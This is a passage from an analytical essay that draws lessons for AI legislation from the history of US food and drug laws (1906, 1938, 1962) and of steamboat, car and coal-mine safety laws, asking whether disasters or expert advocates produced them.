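General concern about AI may not produce the law that worried researchers want. Signé describes a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that public attention to AI on social media shaped the agenda of the US Congress when people discussed AI's economic effects, but not when they discussed its ethical implications. Catastrophic risk doesn't fit neatly into either category, so the study doesn't show whether public worry about it would influence Congress's agenda. If legislators respond mainly to economic worries,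 they could pass a substantial AI law that does little about physical or large-scale harm, unless policy specialists have already drafted provisions to address it.

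## Who produced American food and drug law?

Congress passed the main American food and drug laws in 1906, 1938 and 1962. Each followed shortly after a scandal or a mass poisoning, and each time a bill was already pending. Historians can therefore ask how much the bill's supporters and the public alarm would each have achieved alone. Government scientists helped bring about the first two laws, so those cases are also evidence of what worried researchers can do from inside an agency.

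### Rival explanations of the 1906 act

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned interstate trade in adulterated or misbranded food and drugs. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) tests three explanations of why Congress passed it.

The public interest explanation starts from a real problem. Factories had begun to make food that families once made at home, and buyers could not tell whether a dairy had watered the milk or a grocer had mixed margarine into the butter. State governments had little power over goods from other states. Women's organisations and public health officials asked for honest labels, and politicians could win votes by requiring them.

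According to the theory of regulatory capture, by contrast, firms wanted the law to hurt their rivals. Dairy farmers were competing with margarine, makers of cream-of-tartar baking powder with a cheaper kind based on alum, and distillers of straight whiskey with cheaper blends. Doctors had medical reasons to oppose patent medicines, which were branded remedies sold directly to the public, but they were also losing patients to them. Large food manufacturers were tired of complying with a different law in every state and hoped that a federal law would override the strictest ones.

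The remaining explanation is that officials who wanted larger budgets and journalists who wanted readers brought about the law by frightening a public that knew little about the new products. Law and Libecap find some support for this, because there was little evidence at the time that processed food was poisoning people on a large scale. Scientists who testified to Congress disagreed about whether preservatives such as borax were harmful.

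The chemist Harvey Wiley was the closest equivalent to a worried AI researcher. He led the Bureau of Chemistry, a part of the Department of Agriculture that later became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The bureau published studies of adulterated food from 1887. In the early 1900s Wiley tested how preservatives affected digestion by feeding them to department employees, whom the public came to call the "poison squad". He also spoke regularly at women's clubs, and his bureau gave campaigners chemical analyses of patent medicines.

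Wiley fits all three explanations. He warned the public about products it could not judge, and he ran the agency that would enforce the law. He also detested blended whiskey and worked with distillers of straight whiskey against it. Some state regulators opposed a federal law because they thought he was too close to certain manufacturers.

### Fifteen years of stalemate

Senator Paddock of Nebraska introduced a food bill in 1890 with support from grocers' associations, farm groups and state legislatures. A weakened version passed the Senate in 1892. Corn and hog farmers were among its strongest supporters because other producers were mixing cottonseed oil into lard. Cottonseed oil producers got the House to stop the bill. By 1900, two camps of baking powder makers were so hostile to each other that any wording would have offended one of them. Whiskey blenders fought clauses that would have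 made them list their ingredients. Patent medicine makers fought any bill that covered their products, and newspapers that depended on their advertising sided with them.

Many firms wanted a law, but not the one their competitors wanted. In 1904 the drug maker Eli Lilly petitioned for one pure food bill and against another (Congressional Record, 1904). This complicates the capture explanation, because no industry could pass a bill, although several could block one.

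The states passed laws more easily. Nearly all of them enacted a pure food law between 1880 and 1900, as the default view would predict. But only half of these laws assigned enforcement to a particular agency, and Law and Libecap describe the others as window dressing. They blame the weak enforcement more on small budgets than on corruption. Reformers campaigned in the states too, so these laws don't clearly show what legislatures do unprompted. They do suggest that it was much easier to pass a law than to provide staff to enforce it.

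In autumn 1905 the magazine *Collier's* published a series by Samuel Hopkins Adams, who had worked closely with Wiley on his research. Adams reported that patent medicines contained large amounts of alcohol and opiates and, above all, "undiluted fraud". The American Medical Association's journal reprinted the articles, doctors lobbied Congress, and women's groups across the country sent petitions. One petition, listed in the Congressional Record (1906), came from 42,000 members of the Federation of Women's Clubs. The Senate passed the bill in February 1906, the House followed in June, and President Theodore Roosevelt signed it on 30 June.

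Popular histories often credit *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's novel about the Chicago meatpackers, with producing the food and drug law. Law and Libecap also consider it critical, but the direct result they name is a separate meat inspection law, which Roosevelt signed the same day. The novel ran as a serial in 1905, but the book came out only at the end of February 1906, just after the Senate had voted on the food and drug bill. It may have helped the bill in the House.

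The bill's prospects had improved even before that. On 20 January, The Morning Oregonian's *No Longer a Joke* (1906) reported that it might soon pass the Senate. Senators had once thought it so hopeless that chairing the committee responsible for it meant managing "a dead bill". The newspaper gave much of the credit to the committee's chairman, Weldon Heyburn of Idaho. The House had passed similar bills in each of the two previous Congresses, the second time by 201 votes to 68. So the articles in *Collier's* may explain why the Senate stopped resisting, but they cannot explain why most of the House wanted a law.

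### Testing the explanations on Senate votes

Law and Libecap tested whether the magazine campaign broke the deadlock by comparing two Senate votes. On 3 March 1903 senators decided whether to take up a bill very similar to the later act, and on 21 February 1906 they voted on the act itself. For each vote, Law and Libecap estimated how senators' choices varied with the industries and reform groups in their states, and with party and ideology. If the campaign broke the deadlock, reform groups should have had more influence in 1906 than in 1903, and hostile industries less.

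They measured the strength of reform groups in each state by the dues its residents paid to the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which wanted controls on patent medicines because of the alcohol in them. They measured the patent medicine industry by its production per head. The table gives their estimates, with standard errors (a measure of statistical uncertainty) in brackets. A positive number means that senators from states with more of the thing measured were more likely to vote yes. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

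| | 1903 | 1906 | Change | Change divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperance-union dues | 1.30 (0.95) | 3.87 (1.34) | +2.57 | 1.6 |
| Patent medicine production | −0.73 (0.31) | −0.20 (0.22) | +0.53 | 1.4 |

In 1903, a senator from a state with temperance dues one standard deviation above the average was about five percentage points more likely than average to vote yes. In 1906, the difference was about 15 points. The dues were statistically significant only in 1906, while patent medicine production was significant only in 1903. Law and Libecap concluded that the magazine campaign had strengthened the reformers and made it riskier for politicians to side with the industry.

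However, a significant result and an insignificant one may not differ significantly from each other, so the change between them needs its own test. For temperance dues, the standard error of the change is √(0.95² + 1.34²), or about 1.64, if the two estimates are independent. The change is then 1.6 standard errors, and the change for patent medicines is 1.4. Researchers usually require about two. Chance alone would produce changes at least this large about 12% of the time for temperance dues and 16% for patent medicines.

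This evidence is weak but not worthless. Both changes went in the direction Law and Libecap had predicted. Many of the same senators were present for both votes, so the estimates are not independent, and accounting for that would probably make the changes look somewhat more reliable.

The treatment of absent senators is a bigger problem. In Law and Libecap's data, 71% of senators voted yes in 1906. But Voteview, an archive of congressional votes, records a vote of 63 to 4, which is 94% in favour. The Senate had 90 seats at the time, and 63 is 70% of 90, so Law and Libecap most likely counted absent senators as voting no.

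If so, more than 20 of the "no" votes in their analysis were absences, and only four senators actually voted no. The results for 1906 would then mostly reflect who turned up. Some senators may have stayed away to avoid choosing between medicine makers and angry women's clubs, which would fit Law and Libecap's account, but others were presumably ill or travelling. Leaving out the absentees would not solve the problem, because four opponents are too few for an analysis with ten explanatory factors.

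The two votes also concerned different questions. The 1903 vote was on whether to take up the bill. It came a day before that Congress expired, and a senator who supported the bill might have voted no because other business was more urgent.

Only some of the whiskey results are useful. Blended whiskey appears to have had an enormous negative effect in 1903, but the estimate is probably that extreme because no senator from the three blending states voted yes. The method cannot measure the size of an effect in that situation, so we can learn little from the effect's disappearance by 1906. Senators from states that made straight whiskey were about 40 percentage points more likely to vote yes in both years, so commercial rivalry was still a good predictor of votes after the public became angry.

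The sequence of events is better evidence of the magazine campaign's influence than the statistics are. A House majority supported a federal food law and large manufacturers were asking for uniform rules, so Congress would probably have passed some version within a few years even without the campaign. The drug provisions were less likely to pass without it, because the drug industry and much of the press opposed them, and *Collier's* was attacking that alliance.

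Those provisions were the weakest part of the act. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that its ban on misbranding did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress restored part of the ban in 1912 but required officials to prove fraud, which was very difficult. For example, a company that sold diabetics Banbar, an ineffective extract of horsetail weed, was acquitted.

The businesses that had hoped to gain from the law also did less well than they expected. Wiley enforced it in ways that favoured straight whiskey and food without preservatives, but his successors did not share those preferences. The bureau had little money and little success in court, so it relied mainly on giving technical advice to firms that wanted it. Law and Libecap suggest that the bureau may have been the only lasting winner.

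### The long fight over the 1938 act

FDA officials complained about the 1906 act for years, and successive administrations ignored them. In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, the new assistant secretary of agriculture, asked the agency's chief, Walter Campbell, whether the law was adequate. Campbell said it was not. Tugwell got President Franklin Roosevelt's approval for a new law and set up a drafting group of FDA officials, department lawyers and three outside advisers. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, introduced the bill that June and later admitted that he had not read all of it beforehand.

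David Cavers, a law professor at Duke University, was one of the outside advisers, and his *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* recounts in detail what followed. Cavers wrote that throughout the five years before the act passed "there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would be passed". In his view, the bill's few committed supporters were fighting to keep Congress from passing a law without the provisions that mattered most.

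Cavers thought that food and drug companies were afraid to defeat the bill outright. They had spent years building consumers' goodwill through advertising, and killing the bill might have convinced the public that they had something to hide. It would also have led to another campaign. Their best strategy was therefore to accept a law too weak to interfere with their business but respectable enough to satisfy the public.

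Lawyers for the industry drafted several such bills, and its allies in Congress introduced them. These bills are unusually good evidence of what the law might have looked like if its supporters had given up, because such alternatives are rarely written down. Cavers thought a bill by a committee of the drug trade was "quite the worst" of them, and considered another distinctly better and therefore more dangerous.

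Cavers helped draft the bill and admitted that he was "a biased judge". He had reason to exaggerate how much the bill's supporters achieved. His claim that a law was coming anyway is more credible in this respect, because it gives his own side less credit. But he was writing only months after the act passed, when the outcome could easily seem inevitable. By his own account, the Senate passed the bill in 1935 and the House in 1936, but the two failed to agree on a final version. He also suggested that a less conciliatory sponsor than Copeland might have lost the bill altogether.

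*Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (FDLI, 2018), from the Food and Drug Law Institute, is more doubtful that the law was inevitable. It says it is hard to say how long the law would have taken without public support, or whether it could have passed at all. Cavers's claim also covers only the period from June 1933, when a bill already existed. His account of the earlier years fits the advocacy view better, since the government did nothing about a law it knew was weak until Tugwell asked.

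### How the supporters kept their provisions

The campaign for the 1938 act got far less publicity than the one for the 1906 act. Cavers found that *The New York Times* had put the bill on its front page only once, and then because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Magazines that had campaigned for the 1906 act were silent or hostile, mainly, he thought, because the bill threatened their advertising income. President Roosevelt supported the bill but did not make it a priority.

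The law barred the FDA from spending money to lobby Congress, so its staff assembled an exhibition of products that the 1906 act did not let them stop. According to the Milbank Memorial Fund, one display placed diabetics' letters thanking the makers of Banbar beside the same patients' death certificates. A reporter who came with Eleanor Roosevelt called the exhibition a "Chamber of Horrors". Ruth Lamb, a former advertising writer whom the FDA had hired to educate the public, used the name for a book that brought many women's groups into the campaign.

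Some likely allies did not help. Consumers' Research, the most militant consumer organisation, attacked the first bill as inadequate. When the drafters made concessions to reduce the opposition, the organisation's supporters said they had "emasculated" the bill. Many liberals believed this and lost interest. Cavers thought their absence made it harder to resist the more damaging changes that came later. The women's organisations were also disappointed, but they lobbied harder for the best bill they could get.

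Three disputes took up most of the remaining time. The first was over the FDA's power to seize a product in many places at once, which was quick and effective but forced companies to defend themselves in courts all over the country. In 1935 Senators Bailey of North Carolina and Clark of Missouri, whose states were home to the makers of Vicks remedies and Listerine, persuaded the Senate by 44 votes to 29 to allow only one seizure of most misbranded products, with an exception for those "imminently dangerous to health". Cavers replied that the exception would not cover Banbar, although a diabetic who took it instead of insulin would die just as surely as from poison. Later versions of the bill restricted seizures less.

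The supporters wanted the FDA to police advertising, but they lost that dispute. The FDA's most effective opponent was another government agency, the Federal Trade Commission, which already had that power and lobbied intensively to keep it, with help from the patent medicine makers. The House sided with the commission by 190 votes to 70 in 1936, and Congress settled the matter in the commission's favour in 1938.

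Apple growers, who sprayed their fruit with lead and arsenic, started the dispute over the courts' role. They wanted judges to be able to overrule the Agriculture Department's scientists on how much residue was safe. In 1938 a House committee approved a clause in the food and drug bill that would have let any one of more than 80 district courts suspend a rule nationwide. Henry Wallace, the secretary of agriculture, told Congress that keeping the old law would be better than passing the bill with this clause. The House passed the bill with the clause anyway, but House and Senate negotiators softened the clause in the final version.

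Wallace's letter also shows why passage is a poor measure of success in this case. The law's strongest supporters were prepared to see it fail rather than let its opponents decide its contents.

### What the Elixir deaths added

In the autumn of 1937, the liquid drug Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 105 people, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995). Selling an untested poison as medicine was not illegal. As Ballentine explains, the FDA could seize the product only because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal basis for recovering it. Nearly all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search, and they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

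Cavers admitted that the deaths might have happened even if Congress had already passed one of the earlier bills. Those bills would have given the FDA a better reason to seize the drug, but only once it was on sale. Copeland and Representative Virgil Chapman then introduced bills that required the government to review a new drug's safety before a company could sell it. Congress added a version of Chapman's bill to the main bill. This was the most important change in drug regulation since 1906, because it turned the FDA from an agency that removed bad products into one that also decided whether new drugs could be sold.

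The drafters of 1933 had not proposed anything like it. Their task was to improve the existing system of policing. Cavers thought a broad licensing system would have protected consumers much better, but he believed Congress would never have accepted one. The deaths made a limited version acceptable within months.

A tragedy alone cannot explain this statute, contrary to what Carpenter and Sin's *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* calls the "tragedy narrative". Earlier tragedies had not led Congress to require safety reviews. Campbell pointed out at the time that dinitrophenol, another new drug, had already killed and blinded people and was still doing so. Cinchophen, a painkiller, had caused fatal liver damage. The FDA's *Part II*, a history of the act, adds a radium tonic and an eyelash dye that had blinded at least one woman.

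The Elixir deaths were different partly because so many happened within a few weeks and had a single obvious cause. But by then there was also a bill to which Congress could add a clause, and there were officials ready to explain what the deaths had to do with the law. Wallace sent Congress a report that, according to MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*, presented the deaths as avoidable and as a reason to change the law. Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's history of the FDA, describes officials who repeatedly used such opportunities to extend the agency's powers.

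Opposition to the rest of the bill continued after the tragedy. The House approved the apple growers' clause on 1 June 1938, more than seven months after the deaths became public. Public outrage helped the provision obviously related to the deaths much more than it helped the others.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The next major law began as an effort to lower drug prices. Around 1960 Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee held hearings on drug companies' profits. He proposed shorter patents, limits on marketing and a requirement that companies prove a drug effective as well as safe. He was making little progress, according to *Two Thalidomide Disasters* (Hooper and Henderson, 2024).

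Meanwhile the William S. Merrell company had applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the agency's reviewer, found that the application consisted largely of anecdotes and testimonials from doctors employed by the company. It included rat studies, but nobody had checked whether rats absorbed the drug. She declared the application incomplete, rather than rejecting it, and asked for more data. Under the 1938 act an application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected in time, so this was enough to keep the drug off the market.

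While she waited, doctors in West Germany and Australia discovered that thalidomide caused severe deformities in babies whose mothers had taken it while pregnant. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Hooper and Henderson count 12 in the United States.

Hooper and Henderson are hostile to the FDA and dispute Kelsey's reputation as a heroine. They say she delayed because she had lost some of the company's papers, but their only evidence is the word of one former colleague. They have a stronger case that neither she nor anyone else at the agency knew about the birth defects before the discoveries abroad. Kelsey doubted the quality of the evidence, and in this case that was enough to delay approval.

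Thalidomide had never gone on sale in the United States, so Americans might have paid little attention to it. Kefauver encouraged the press to cover the story, and in July 1962 *The Washington Post* published a report by Morton Mintz about Kelsey and the disaster she had helped prevent. Within a few weeks President Kennedy went from opposing Kefauver's bill to calling it too weak. He signed the Kefauver–Harris Amendments that October.

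The new law required companies to prove that a drug worked, but thalidomide did work as a sedative, and the problem was its safety. Hooper and Henderson quote two drug researchers who believed that even the new rules would not have kept it off the market, because the usual animal tests would have missed the birth defects. Hooper and Henderson see the law as opportunism, but they leave out that it also ended automatic approval, the weakness that had made Kelsey's persistence necessary. Still, Kefauver had proposed requiring proof of effectiveness before the scandal that got it through Congress, and his proposed limits on patents did not survive.

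That proposal may or may not have been good policy. Hooper and Henderson cite a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who found that the FDA approved 61% fewer new drugs after 1962 than expected from earlier trends. His estimate depends on how long those trends would have continued, and some of the missing drugs may have been useless. Still, a crisis can lead legislators to pass a ready proposal before anyone has carefully weighed its costs.

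Other countries had the same disaster but no similar bill, and they took longer to pass comparable laws. Thalidomide's German maker withdrew it in November 1961, and British sales stopped within days. Congress acted about 11 months later. Britain set up an expert committee in 1963 to review new drugs, but cooperation was voluntary, and Parliament did not create a binding system until the Medicines Act of 1968. West Germany, where the drug had done the most harm, did not pass a law fully requiring proof of safety and effectiveness until 1976.

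All three countries eventually legislated, as the default view would predict, but they did so up to 14 years apart, and the country with the fewest victims acted first. The size of a disaster therefore does not determine how soon a law follows. The United States had two advantages, Kefauver's bill and an agency that had been reviewing new drugs since 1938, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. The comparison is also stronger evidence for the value of having a bill ready than for the value of warnings by researchers, because Kefauver was a politician who began with a complaint about prices.

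### Passage, timing, content and durability

The table sorts the evidence by what the advocates, including officials and legislators, probably changed in each law.

| | 1906 | 1938 | 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | Some food law was likely anyway; controls on medicines were less certain | Likely once a bill existed, but officials had to start the process | Some reform was likely eventually, judging by Britain and West Germany |
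| Timing | Probably earlier by some years, mainly because of the press campaign that Wiley helped | Officials began the process; the Elixir deaths hastened its end | Probably earlier by several years, because Kefauver had a bill and sought publicity |
| Content | Controls on medicines, but with a serious gap | Large effect on enforcement powers; safety review needed both the deaths and the officials | Proof of effectiveness came from Kefauver's existing bill |
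| Durability | Weak; courts and small budgets limited it until Congress replaced it | Strong; still the basis of FDA regulation | Strong; proof of effectiveness is still required |

The 1938 entries on content are the most reliable, because the rival bills survive and Cavers recorded who fought for which clause. The 1906 entries on timing depend on a guess about how long the Senate would have kept resisting, so they are the least reliable.

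Earlier laws also helped produce later ones. The 1906 act did little about patent medicines, but it gave a small group of government scientists the job of enforcing it. They learned where it failed, and in 1933 they supplied most of the ideas for its replacement. That replacement created the review of new drugs under which Kelsey examined thalidomide. A weak law can matter more than its early results suggest if it leaves behind an agency whose staff understand its faults and want to correct them.

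## Did accidents or experts bring safety law for steamboats, cars and coal mines?

Steamboats, cars and coal mines are the best cases for the default view. All three killed people often and in public, so people could see the danger without an expert to prove it. If accidents alone can produce good safety legislation, they should have done so here. Congress eventually passed strong laws on all three, but only decades after the danger had become obvious, and for steamboats and mines only after weaker laws had failed.

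### Steamboats

Robert Fulton's *Clermont* travelled up the Hudson in 1807 and showed that steamboats were practical. In 1816 a boiler on the *Washington*, an Ohio River boat, exploded and killed several people. Many more explosions followed, partly because the fastest boats won the most passengers, so crews raced one another. Congress did not pass a safety law until 1838.

France acted 15 years before the United States. In 1823 its government consulted the Academy of Sciences and then required owners to have high-pressure boilers tested and fitted with safety devices. France had far fewer steamboats than the United States, so the number of accidents cannot explain the difference. It had a corps of state engineers who could write and apply technical rules, though French governments were also generally more willing to regulate private business.

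American engineers first had to settle why boilers exploded. Many thought explosions so violent must have an unusual cause, such as hydrogen forming when water touched red-hot iron. In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, set up a committee to investigate. The Treasury paid for its apparatus, in what historians often call the first federal grant for experimental research. The committee built a small boiler with thick glass windows and watched what happened as it let the water run low, overheated the metal and raised the pressure. It found no explosive gas, and it found that a steady rise in ordinary steam pressure could burst a boiler as violently as any sudden event. Other experiments measured how much strength boiler iron lost when hot.

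These results mattered for legislation because an inspector can find thin metal or a jammed safety valve but can't prevent a freak event. In 1836 the committee recommended a law requiring regular inspections and hydrostatic tests, in which an inspector pumps water into a boiler at more than its working pressure to see whether it holds.

Congress had these recommendations for two years before it acted. In December 1837 President Van Buren asked for a law, citing that year's accidents. On 25 April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, and about 150 of its 260 to 280 passengers died or went missing. The first Steamboat Act became law 73 days later, on 7 July.

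The act used little of the committee's work. Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a legal article on the lessons of early safety laws for AI, notes that the act required inspectors to make sure that hulls were sound and boilers safe, without defining either term, and required owners to carry "suitable" lifeboats. Local judges, who knew no more about boilers than Congress did, appointed the inspectors. Anyone with a financial interest in building steamboats was barred from serving as an inspector, which excluded many of the people who understood them. One inspector might therefore pass a boat that another would have rejected. Lindsey allows that the act may have achieved its stated aim, because its title promised only "better" security for passengers.

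The 1838 steamboat act fits neither view well. A disaster hurried the law through Congress, but the law was too vague to do much. The engineers had a sound proposal ready, but Congress left out most of it. Many members doubted that the federal government should tell owners how to run their property, and the engineers could not answer that objection with experiments on boiler iron.

The next attempt was more successful, and an engineer contributed more to it. In 1851 Alfred Guthrie of Illinois inspected about 200 steamboats at his own expense to learn why their boilers failed. He took his findings to the Senate, where John Davis of Massachusetts used them in drafting a new bill. Then, on 28 July 1852, at least 70 people died near New York City in the *Henry Clay* disaster. The steamboat had been racing another down the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats. President Fillmore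 signed the second Steamboat Act 33 days later, on 30 August.

This act listed the materials that builders could use for boilers, required a hydrostatic test and set maximum pressures. It also specified how many lifeboats and life preservers a boat must carry, and made pilots and engineers prove their competence to get a licence. Nobody could have worked all this out in 33 days. Lindsey calls the *Henry Clay* disaster an explosion, but it was a fire. A fire can explain the urgency and perhaps the lifeboats, but it would not have led anyone to write the rules about boiler plate, which came from the engineers.

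Deadlier accidents in the previous five years had not prompted Congress to act in the same way. Lindsey suggests this one did because it happened beside a large city and many of the victims were wealthy or prominent. The worst accident had a much slower effect. On 27 April 1865 the *Sultana*, carrying more than 2,400 people, blew up on the Mississippi near Memphis and killed an estimated 1,700 or more, most of them Union soldiers returning home from Confederate prison camps. The newspapers were still full of Lincoln's assassination. Congress did not pass its next major steamboat act until February 1871, nearly six years later.

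| Disaster | Deaths | Time until the next act |
|---|---|---|
| *Moselle*, 1838 | About 150 | 73 days |
| *Henry Clay*, 1852 | At least 70 | 33 days |
| *Sultana*, 1865 | Probably over 1,700 | 5 years and 10 months |

Corrupt or careless officials had let the *Sultana* sail with a badly patched boiler and far too many passengers. Stricter standards would not have helped much when people ignored the existing ones. The 1871 act therefore created a national Steamboat Inspection Service with uniform qualifications for inspectors, and allowed them to limit passenger numbers. The Coast Guard still traces its marine safety work to that act.

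An effective law came 36 years after the *Washington* explosion if the 1852 act counts as effective, and 55 years after if only the 1871 act does. Lindsey prefers the later date but accepts that the 1852 act made steamboats safer. Either way, boilers kept exploding for at least 16 years after the Franklin Institute explained how to prevent many of the explosions.

### Cars

Cars killed far more people than steamboats, but usually one or two at a time. American road deaths passed 30,000 a year in 1930 without causing Congress to regulate how manufacturers built cars. For decades the industry and most safety organisations blamed crashes on bad driving and saw education, policing and better roads as the answers. They could also point to progress, because deaths per mile driven had fallen to less than half their 1930s level. That trend reversed in 1962, when the rate rose from 5.2 to 5.3 deaths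 per 100 million miles and total deaths reached a record 41,000.

A small group of researchers had instead been asking why some people survived crashes that killed others. In 1942 Hugh De Haven, an engineer who had survived a plane crash while training as a pilot in the First World War, published a study of people who had lived through falls of 50 to 150 feet. He concluded that the human body could withstand great force if something spread it out and slowed the body gradually. At Cornell University's medical college he applied this to aircraft and then to cars. He compared passengers to badly packed fragile goods. In a crash, passengers hit a rigid steering column or a metal dashboard, or flew out through a door that had burst open.

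Physicians who treated the injured came to similar conclusions. Some surgeons had wanted padded dashboards since the 1930s, and in the 1950s the American College of Surgeons urged manufacturers to install seat belts. William Haddon, a physician at New York State's health department, argued that researchers should study crash injuries as they studied epidemics, by looking for the point where the harm was easiest to stop.

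This changed what a government could usefully do. It had almost no hope of persuading tens of millions of drivers to be careful all the time, but a law on car design had to change the behaviour of only a few companies. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a former aide to New York's governor, made this case in a 1959 magazine article, "Epidemic on the Highways". He later became an assistant secretary of labor and hired a young lawyer, Ralph Nader, to work on car safety.

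Congress had also shown some interest in car safety on its own. Representative Kenneth Roberts of Alabama began holding hearings in 1956, and in 1964 he won a law requiring safety features in cars the federal government bought. In July 1965 a Senate subcommittee under Abraham Ribicoff questioned the heads of General Motors. Senator Robert Kennedy got them to admit that the company had made $1.7 billion the year before and spent about $1.25 million on outside safety research.

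Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* that November. He relied heavily on the crash researchers' work and accused manufacturers of selling cars they knew to be dangerous, above all General Motors' Corvair. President Johnson announced in January 1966 that he would propose a road safety law. The bill he proposed in March allowed the government to set standards for new cars but did not require it to.

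The press then discovered that General Motors had hired private detectives to investigate Nader. The detectives had questioned people who knew him about his politics and private life. On 22 March the company's president, James Roche, apologised before Ribicoff's subcommittee, with television cameras present. The scandal turned a technical subject into a story about a giant company and one critic. Congress made the standards compulsory, and the Senate and House each first passed the bill with no recorded votes against it. Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September 1966 and put Haddon in charge of the new agency.

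The focusing event for car safety law was the scandal over General Motors' investigation of Nader, not an accident. The company had no reason to investigate him until he attacked it, so the scandal would not have happened without the advocates. A campaign can provoke its opponents into producing a shock, whereas the default view treats shocks as events that happen to a government whether or not anyone campaigns.

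The president had promised a law two months before the scandal, so the scandal probably did not decide whether one passed. It had more effect on the law's strength, since few senators wanted to defend the industry that spring. Even then, Congress rejected criminal penalties for companies that deliberately broke the rules. The researchers' influence came earlier and is easier to trace. If Congress had still blamed crashes on bad driving, it would have had little reason to regulate steering columns. It might have spent more on driver education and highways instead, and it did pass a separate act that year to support state programmes of that kind.

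The act lasted, but enforcing it was slow. In 1969 the agency first proposed requiring cars to protect people who did not fasten their belts, for instance with airbags. Manufacturers challenged the rule in court and lobbied the federal government against it, and it began to apply only in 1986.

### Coal mines

Coal mining has the longest record of laws that followed disasters. Hechler (1975), in *The Development of the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act*, reports an industry saying that dead miners were the most powerful influence on mining legislation. Ken Hechler was a West Virginia congressman who helped pass the 1969 act, so he was well informed but not neutral.

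An explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed 362 miners in 1907. The states already had safety laws, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The job safety law of 1970* (1981) calls them a badly flawed patchwork. Many legislatures did not pay for enforcement, and inspectors were often political appointees who sometimes had no right to enter a workplace. States with strong laws tended to lose industry to states with weak ones, which gave each state a reason to regulate lightly.

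Congress responded to Monongah and other disasters by creating the Bureau of Mines in 1910. The bureau could study explosions, but the act that created it expressly denied its staff any authority to inspect mines, according to the US Department of Labor. A bill to allow inspections passed the Senate in early 1940, stalled in a House committee, and became law in 1941. Inspectors could now enter mines and report hazards, but could not order owners to fix them. In 1947 an explosion at Centralia, Illinois, killed 111 men after inspectors had repeatedly reported dangerous coal dust there. Another Illinois explosion, at West Frankfort in 1951, prompted a 1952 act that gave federal inspectors limited powers to close dangerous mines.

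So for 60 years accidents brought laws, as the default view predicts. Each law fixed some of the problems the last disaster had exposed and left mine owners most of their freedom.

On 20 November 1968 an explosion at a mine in Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners. Television crews filmed Tony Boyle, president of the United Mine Workers, defending the industry's safety record in front of the smoking mine, which shocked many viewers. Although Hechler had campaigned hard for the law himself, he doubted that any law would have passed in 1969 without the anger over Farmington.

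But the act Congress passed also dealt with black lung, or pneumoconiosis, a disease unrelated to explosions. Breathing coal dust for years causes it, and it is irreversible. Britain had been compensating miners for the disease since 1943, after its Medical Research Council studied it in South Wales. In the United States, many company doctors still told miners that the dust did them little harm.

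Three West Virginia physicians, I. E. Buff, Donald Rasmussen and Hawey Wells, set out to change this. In the winter of 1968–69 they travelled from one mining town to another, explaining the disease at public meetings, where Wells would crumble a slice of dried, blackened lung in his hand. In February 1969 miners went on strike, against their union's wishes, for a state law to compensate victims. About 43,000 stopped work and shut down West Virginia's mines for three weeks, until the governor signed a compensation law.

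Hechler's account gives good evidence of what Congress might have done without them. Early in 1969 the union asked him and other members from coal districts to introduce separate bills on safety and health. It did not intend to push for any law on dust or black lung that year, and told him it had "taken a poll" that showed Congress would not pass one. It planned a modest safety bill, roughly what earlier disasters had produced. According to Hechler, the strike forced the union to change course, and so did the decision in May by Joseph "Jock" Yablonski, a union official, to run against Boyle for the presidency.

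The Nixon administration wanted to allow 4.5 milligrams of dust per cubic metre of air instead of 3. It also opposed compensation for black lung and defended a review board, dominated by mine operators, that could overrule inspectors. It lost on all three, and the act limited dust to 3 milligrams at first and 2 after three years.

Some of the changes that the House made on the floor seem to have come from people who understood the disease. One let disabled miners qualify for payments through lung function tests as well as X-rays. Rasmussen had been showing that some miners with nearly normal X-rays could not get enough oxygen into their blood when they exercised. An explosion would not have suggested this change to anyone, though the match with Rasmussen's findings does not prove that his research produced it.

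The physicians explained the miners' breathlessness to them and answered the company doctors, but they could not have won this without the miners, who could stop coal production. At the end of December, while Nixon was still undecided about a veto, Hechler chartered two small planes to bring seven Farmington widows to the White House. Nixon signed the bill on 30 December without a ceremony and issued a statement full of reservations.

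His administration then enforced it badly. In February 1970 the White House dismissed John O'Leary, the director of the Bureau of Mines, who had introduced unannounced inspections. The act required weekly spot inspections at each of about 200 especially hazardous mines, but inspectors averaged 20 a week in total in the summer of 1970. By Hechler's figures, 256 coal miners died in accidents that year, compared with 203 in 1969, and the government later collected only about a quarter of a potential $48 million in fines.

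The 1969 act did significantly reduce the rate of fatal accidents over a longer period, which is a better measure of its effect than one bad year. It also had defenders in Congress. According to the Byrd Center's *The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977*, Congress expanded black lung benefits in 1972 and later replaced the act with a broader one that also covered other kinds of mine. The 1977 act moved enforcement to the Labor Department, which Hechler had proposed every year since 1969, because the Interior Department was also responsible for encouraging coal production.

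### Why one safety law led to another

Between 1966 and 1970 Congress passed safety laws for cars, gas pipelines, coal mines and workplaces in general. Blackwell (1973), in *Federal Safety Laws March On*, told a conference on mine safety that more might be coming. To find out why so many passed so close together, the political scientist Jack Walker (1977), in *Setting the Agenda in the U.S. Senate*, compared trends for several of these laws in the death rate, the number of publications written for experts, and the column inches the subject took up in the index of *The New York Times*.

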